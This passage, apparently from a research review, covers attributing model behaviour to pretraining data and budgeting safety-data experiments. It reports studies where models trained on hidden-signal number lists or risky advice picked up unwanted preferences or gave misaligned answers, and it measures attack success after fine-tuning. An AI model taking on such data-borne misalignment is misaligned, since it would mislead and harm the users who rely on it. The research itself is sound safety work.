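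Matlin and colleagues accept many of these limits but still argue that attribution should guide pretraining. In their view, a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but what the top-scoring documents have in common can be useful in later runs. If a developer can identify that property, they can test it on a new corpus and turn it into a filter that takes little compute and needs no further attribution. For example, if refusal dialogues score highly mainly when the assistant explains the harm, a developer could train on dialogues with and without explanations to test whether the explanations matter, and use the answer in every later model.

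They think attribution is most likely to be worth its cost in two situations. One is when a broad category contains documents with opposite effects that cancel out, so that adding or removing the whole category appears to do nothing. The other is when there are several plausible explanations for an effect and each implies a different rule for choosing data. They also separate the claims that people make from attribution, which need different evidence. Applied to refusal dialogues, the first four are:

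| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These dialogues contributed to refusals | Attribution scores with a stated target | Whether more of them would help |
| They worked because they give reasons | Comparison with other explanations, such as length or wording | Whether the model really depends on the reasons |
| The pattern predicts new results | Predictions checked on data not used to find it | Whether changing the data has the predicted effect |
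| Adding reasons makes a model safer | Training that changes only this | Whether reasons work for the supposed cause, or in other models |

A fifth claim, about how the data shapes the model's internal computation, needs separate evidence again.

Attribution also has an advantage when the cause of a behavior isn't visible in the text. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of numbers written by another model that had a favorite animal. The trained models picked up the preference, even though a content filter would find only numbers in the lists. EK-FAC scores for single tokens separated the responsible data from the rest in all nine combinations of model and animal, but the strength of the separation varied about fivefold. Scores for whole lists did not clearly separate the data in three of the nine, and the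 researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if filters based on attribution don't beat filters based on perplexity or classifiers on a new corpus with equal total compute, including the compute used to find the property the filter is built on. In their example test, a developer looks for a property in 10 billion tokens, builds a filter from it, and uses the filter to choose training data from a separate pool of 20 billion. The competing methods get extra training tokens or tuning runs to make up for the compute they saved, and each method gets at least three pretraining runs. If attribution fails to win on two different target abilities, the position is refuted at that scale.

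Nobody appears to have run this test. IF-Guide doesn't meet the standard because it selected tokens from the same corpus that the new models trained on. It also hasn't been compared with a token classifier that needs little compute, counting the compute used for attribution.

### The case for direct training and cheap classifiers

A developer who wants to credit a known intervention needs attribution less than someone investigating an unexplained behavior. Attribution finds the responsible documents among hundreds of millions, but refusal dialogues and rephrased pages are already labeled. The developer can train a model without them to see what changes. Scoring also takes a lot of compute. Even with the smallest model and several shortcuts, Coalson and colleagues needed 7.5 hours on an H100 GPU to score a billion tokens. At that rate, scoring SafeLM's 600 billion training tokens would take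 about 4,500 GPU-hours, nearly as much as pretraining another model of that size.

When researchers do need to find the responsible documents, simpler methods often work as well or better. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so they knew which half caused the misbehavior. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. One of the methods was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

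| Method of choosing | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misbehavior, so even the number of bad examples removed is a poor predictor of how much misbehavior will fall.

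EK-FAC did better in other experiments. Paulo and colleagues also tried an even mixture of good and bad advice. EK-FAC changed the rate of misbehavior about as much as WildGuard, a safety classifier, even though WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly. When all the advice was bad, EK-FAC did better than WildGuard. Classifiers seem good at finding harmful text, and attribution may help when the developer needs to know which harmful text matters most.

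Kowal and colleagues found a similar division. Their simplest method measures how strongly each example activates an "evil" direction inside the model. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 19 minutes for influence functions. On real conversation data, it was the best method they tried. A model trained on the 5% of examples the method ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the harmful data was mathematics containing mistakes, which doesn't look evil.

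### From scores to a training run

For an intervention whose documents the developer can already identify, the best plan is usually to train with and without it and skip the scores. They are more useful for suggesting a component that nobody has thought of, or for splitting a broad one into parts. A developer could use them as follows:

1. Pick a component that is too broad to be informative, such as all refusal dialogues. Sort it into groups by properties that anyone can check, such as the type of harm, the length, or whether the assistant gives reasons.
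2. Score a random sample from each group. Use a model from the training stage at which the outcome matters, and score refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Compare the groups' averages, then repeat with a second trained model to see whether the order holds.
3. Rank the same samples with a language-model judge or a probe. If the rankings agree, use the cheaper method from then on.
4. Write down what the scores predict, then test it with short training branches. Leave out the top-scoring group in one branch and an equal amount of randomly chosen dialogues in another.
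5. Train two more branches, one with the top-scoring group as the only refusal data and one with an equal random sample. Without these, a group that is effective but redundant would look useless.
6. If the group passes, make it a factor in the main factorial experiment. Take its effect from the models trained there, and report the scores only as the reason for testing it.

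## Budgeting and ordering a study

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between full training runs, branches, small models and attribution. Measuring the compute each one needs in full training runs makes them easier to compare.

### What one training run costs

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

6 × N × D

arithmetic operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

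| | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Reported H100-hours | 4,600 to 5,400 | About 20,000 |
| Rental at $2.95 an hour | $14,000 to $16,000 | $59,000 |

The hours in the first column come from Sam and colleagues' hardware and training time, and those in the second come from Tice and colleagues. In both cases, an H100 performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. Dividing 6ND by that number gives a reasonable first estimate of the H100-hours needed for other models of this size.

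The rental rate is the H100 price for 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices vary between sellers. At the mid-October median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the cost of the larger run would rise to $71,000. Prices also change quickly (the newer H200 chip became 14.7% more expensive in the last week of November), so a developer should recalculate the budget before each stage of a study.

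### What each method costs

The next table compares nine ways to study five components of a recipe, each of which can be on or off. One full run means the 6.9-billion-parameter run above. A finished model of that size takes up about 14 GB, and a checkpoint for resuming training takes up about 83 GB because it also includes the optimizer's running averages.

| Method | One-time cost, in full runs | Extra cost per behavior | Storage | What it estimates | What it misses |
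|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 6 | Testing only | 83 GB | Each component's effect alone | Interactions |
| Full factorial | 32 | Testing only | 440 GB | Every effect and interaction | Noise, unless some runs are repeats |
| 16-run fraction | 16 | Testing only | 220 GB | Main effects and two-factor interactions | Aliased higher interactions, and noise |
| 16 midtraining branches | 1.5, plus 0.9 if no starting checkpoint exists | Testing only | 300 GB | Effects of late changes | Effects of early exposure |
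| 64 proxy runs | 0.24 | Testing only | 90 GB | Effects in small models | Effects that change with size |
| Shared run | 1 | Testing only | 14 GB | Effects on separate outcomes | Components that affect the same outcome |
| Gradient attribution | 0.2 with a very small scoring model, at least 1 with the full model | Little with stored gradients, otherwise another full scan | 2 to 70 TB for stored gradients | Slight reweighting of text in a finished model | Removal of a whole component |
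| MAGIC | None | 3 to 5 full runs | 1.4 to 30 TB | Slight reweighting of text during one run | Large changes and other seeds |
| Datamodels | Tens to thousands | Testing only | 14 GB per model | Average effects across random subsets | Interactions |

The proxy row is for the 16-run fraction at two sizes, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, with two seeds each and 20 billion tokens per run. The range for datamodels is Bordt and Pawelczyk's range for attribution methods that rely on retraining. With only five components, a balanced factorial is a better choice than datamodels.

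A developer can test trained models on any behavior, including one that nobody had thought of when the study began, whereas attribution can require a new round of computation for each new behavior.

Gradient methods do most of their computation once. In *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, computing TRAK's gradients for 100,000 training images took about 16 GPU-hours, and each query then took one minute. For text, software from Quirke and colleagues can either store the gradients or score documents as it computes them. The second option needs little storage, but the queries must be chosen in advance.

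Stored gradients can take a lot of space. A 550-billion-token corpus contains about 270 million passages of 2,048 tokens. Compressing each passage's gradient to 4,096 numbers of two bytes each would take 2.2 TB. Quirke and colleagues used 1,024 numbers for each weight matrix in their accuracy test. Storing that many for a model with 128 weight matrices would take about 70 TB. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a way to store smaller factors of the compressed gradients instead.

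The 0.2 in the table assumes the scoring speed that Coalson and colleagues reached with a 160-million-parameter model. Scoring with the full model instead takes at least as much compute as one full run, because computing a gradient for every document takes about as many operations as training on it.

MAGIC needs no large one-time computation, but it needs a lot of compute for each target behavior. Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute for one target at three to five times that of training the model. On a small image dataset, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single target, but their running time hardly grew as targets were added, so MAGIC would become the slower method somewhere between 20 and 100 targets. For a safety study, the relevant comparison is with retraining. Attributing attack success, over-refusal and misaligned choices at two stages of training involves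 six targets, for which MAGIC would need as much compute as 18 to 30 full training runs. A factorial experiment with 16 training runs needs less compute and measures the components' effects directly.

Combining targets, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces the number of backward passes, but each remaining pass needs an extra forward calculation through training, which offsets some of the compute saved.

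MAGIC's storage depends on how many intermediate states the software keeps. Quirke and colleagues offer two versions. Storage in the first grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The second needs less compute, but its storage grows with the square root of the number of steps. A run of 130,000 steps requires very roughly 17 saved states with the first version and 360 with the second, which gives the table's figures of 1.4 and 30 TB.

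There is also evidence that MAGIC fails over a whole pretraining run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies the gradient by more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size gave finite scores, but their correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2. MAGIC worked well over 100-step windows in a slightly larger model, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99.

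A 100-step window would take less than half a percent of the compute of a full run, but it can be used to answer only a narrow question. The rankings of individual passages did not carry over to other seeds, though patterns across kinds of data did. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were each overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages, and the scores made the two kinds look similarly important. To find out how much each kind mattered, Lee and colleagues deleted each one separately and trained again from a checkpoint, using three seeds. Of 200 test problems, models solved none when trained without worked examples, 126 without arithmetic facts, and 148 after random deletions.

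### Costs that budgets often leave out

Preparing the data can take more compute than training on it. Maini and colleagues scored text with two classifiers, one of them a language model with seven billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if this classifier scored all 600 billion tokens, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, 1.4 times as many as SafeLM's pretraining.

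Generating over 100 billion tokens of rephrased text with an eight-billion-parameter model took at least another 1.6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, about a quarter of the compute for a SafeLM run. Processing the original documents would double that if they were as long as the rephrased ones. Scoring and rephrasing need to be done only once, because every configuration can use the same scores and rewritten documents. A developer can avoid much of this computation by using the classifier and datasets that Maini and colleagues released.

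Every configuration also needs compute for post-training. Tice and colleagues trained each model on about four billion tokens of conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the conversations alone takes 0.7% of the compute for a full run. Allowing 1% of a full run per model, or 200 H100-hours, should cover both steps and a round of benign fine-tuning. A developer who tries both ordinary and adapted post-training, as advised earlier, should double this.

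Generating test answers takes very little compute, but checking the judge takes people's time. Hand-labeling 100 answers from each of 16 models takes about 27 hours at one minute per answer.

To stay within budget, researchers most often cut repeat runs. Tice and colleagues explain that limited resources kept them from training with several seeds. Sengupta repeated every configuration, but the 9.6 billion tokens reported for those 32 runs leave out learning-rate trials, diagnostic runs and some extra repeats. Sengupta also found two bugs during development. One let the model see the next token, which made its loss look excellent, and tests on narrower models had missed it. Allowing 10% to 20% for failed runs seems sensible.

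### A staged plan for five components

Suppose the five components are rephrasing, refusal dialogues, tags, moral-education articles and documents about well-behaved AI. Before training anything, the developer should write down the smallest effect that would change the recipe, in this case a five-point cut in attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning. They should also set limits for side effects, such as no more than a three-point rise in over-refusal.

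| Stage | Training | Full runs | H100-hours | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fine-tune and test six released SafeLM models | Under 0.01 | 100 | $300 |
| Noise estimate | 6 branches of 50 billion tokens | 0.55 | 10,900 | $32,000 |
| Small-scale screen | 64 proxy runs | 0.24 | 4,700 | $14,000 |
| Main experiment | 16 branches of 50 billion tokens | 1.45 | 29,100 | $86,000 |
| Confirmation | 2 to 4 full runs | 2 to 4 | 40,000 to 80,000 | $118,000 to $236,000 |
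| Post-training for all new models | | 0.3 | 6,000 | $18,000 |

The total is 4.5 to 6.5 full runs, or roughly $270,000 to $390,000. Training the 16-run fraction at full length would cost about $940,000 before any confirmation. The plan assumes a suitable starting checkpoint exists and the data is ready.

In the audit, the developer lists how the released models differ, gives them the same post-training and tests them. The developer can then drop any component whose effect existing models already show clearly enough in a similar recipe. The study should stop here if the developer can drop all five, or if no plausible result would change the recipe.

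The developer trains three branches with none of the five components and three with all of them, each with a different data order. The developer then uses these six runs to estimate σ, the run-to-run noise, and to check whether the full recipe has any effect to divide among its components.

The main experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a five-point effect if σ is at most about 3.1 points. If σ is between 3.1 and 4.4, the developer should plan to run each of the 16 branches twice. If σ is above 4.4, two runs per branch are not enough, and the developer can find a less noisy test, accept that only larger effects will be detectable, or stop. Six runs give only a rough estimate of σ, since the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

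If the full recipe barely differs from the baseline, a harmful component may be offsetting the benefit of the others. Researchers can use the screen to check for this using few resources, and should stop the study if they find no sign of such a component.

**Small-scale screen.** The developer uses the proxy runs to catch faults in the data, choose doses and check the tests. If nearly every model has an ASR close to zero, the developer needs a harder test before going on. The developer should drop a component only if it breaks the limits on side effects at both sizes and at every dose tried. A weak effect on ASR is not a good enough reason to drop one, because some effects appear only in larger models. If one component is dropped, the 16 branches of the next stage can cover every combination of the remaining four.

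**Main experiment.** The developer trains the 16-run fraction as branches, in random order. All branches keep the most harmful documents, which the tags need. If σ is 3 points, each main effect has a standard error of 1.5. Because σ comes from so few repeats, the 95% margin is about 2.6 standard errors, or 3.9 points, which gives this rule:

- If a component cuts ASR by more than 3.9 points, it goes on to confirmation.
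- If it cuts ASR by less than 1.1 points, the developer drops it, because a five-point benefit is then outside the margin.
- If the cut is in between, the developer keeps the component if it is cheap and has no side effects. For an expensive one, such as rephrasing, they can repeat the 16 branches with new seeds for another 1.5 full runs.

These margins apply to one component at a time. To be 95% sure about all five together, the developer would need a margin of about 6 points or a better estimate of σ. Sengupta got a much more precise estimate by combining two runs of each of 15 configurations with five runs of a sixteenth.

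Branches only test changes made late in training, so the developer confirms the chosen recipe by training one model on it from the start and another on a version that lacks one component. It is best to leave out the component whose timing seems most likely to matter, such as tags or rephrasing.

The two single full runs are meant to reveal a large disagreement with the branches. They can't confirm a five-point effect, because with σ at 3 points their difference has a standard error of 4.2, so they would reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more. If the gap between them differs from the branches' prediction by more than about 11 points, the developer should trust the full runs and treat the other branch results as evidence about late additions only. The second pair lowers the reliably detectable gap to about 10 points and is worth paying for only if the first pair leaves a decision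 open.

### With compute for only one full run

A lab that can afford only one full training run should start from someone else's checkpoint if it can, rather than train a single new model. Tice and colleagues released their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and their extra final stage of training used only a billion tokens. A stage of that length takes about 36 H100-hours, or $107. Post-training the resulting model costs about five times as much.

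The audit stays the same, but the study has to leave out filtering and rephrasing because such short, late branches can't test them. The remaining four components can be combined in 16 ways. Training each combination twice as a one-billion-token branch takes about as much compute as 0.4 full runs, including post-training. If σ is 3 points, the study would probably detect a main effect of 3.4 points, but the result would apply only to late additions to this one checkpoint.

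The other 0.6 covers six branches of 50 billion tokens each. Three should use the best combination, and three should use the same combination without its most expensive component. If the two groups score about the same, the lab can drop that component, though this comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. If the short branches show no component with a useful effect, the lab should save the remaining compute.

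A lab that has to train its own model can avoid training a separate control by copying a published model's training recipe and changing only the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this with OLMo-2-1B, so they had to train only the version with their experiments. For a safety recipe that combines several data changes, this comparison estimates only their combined effect, and differences in hardware or code could also affect the estimate.

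The lab can study several questions in the same run if their outcomes are separate. Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the probability their model assigned to certain planted facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared. The final probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. A lab could use this method to estimate how often a dangerous fact can appear before a model learns it. The lab should also save a checkpoint before the learning rate falls, so that it can run short branches if more compute becomes available.
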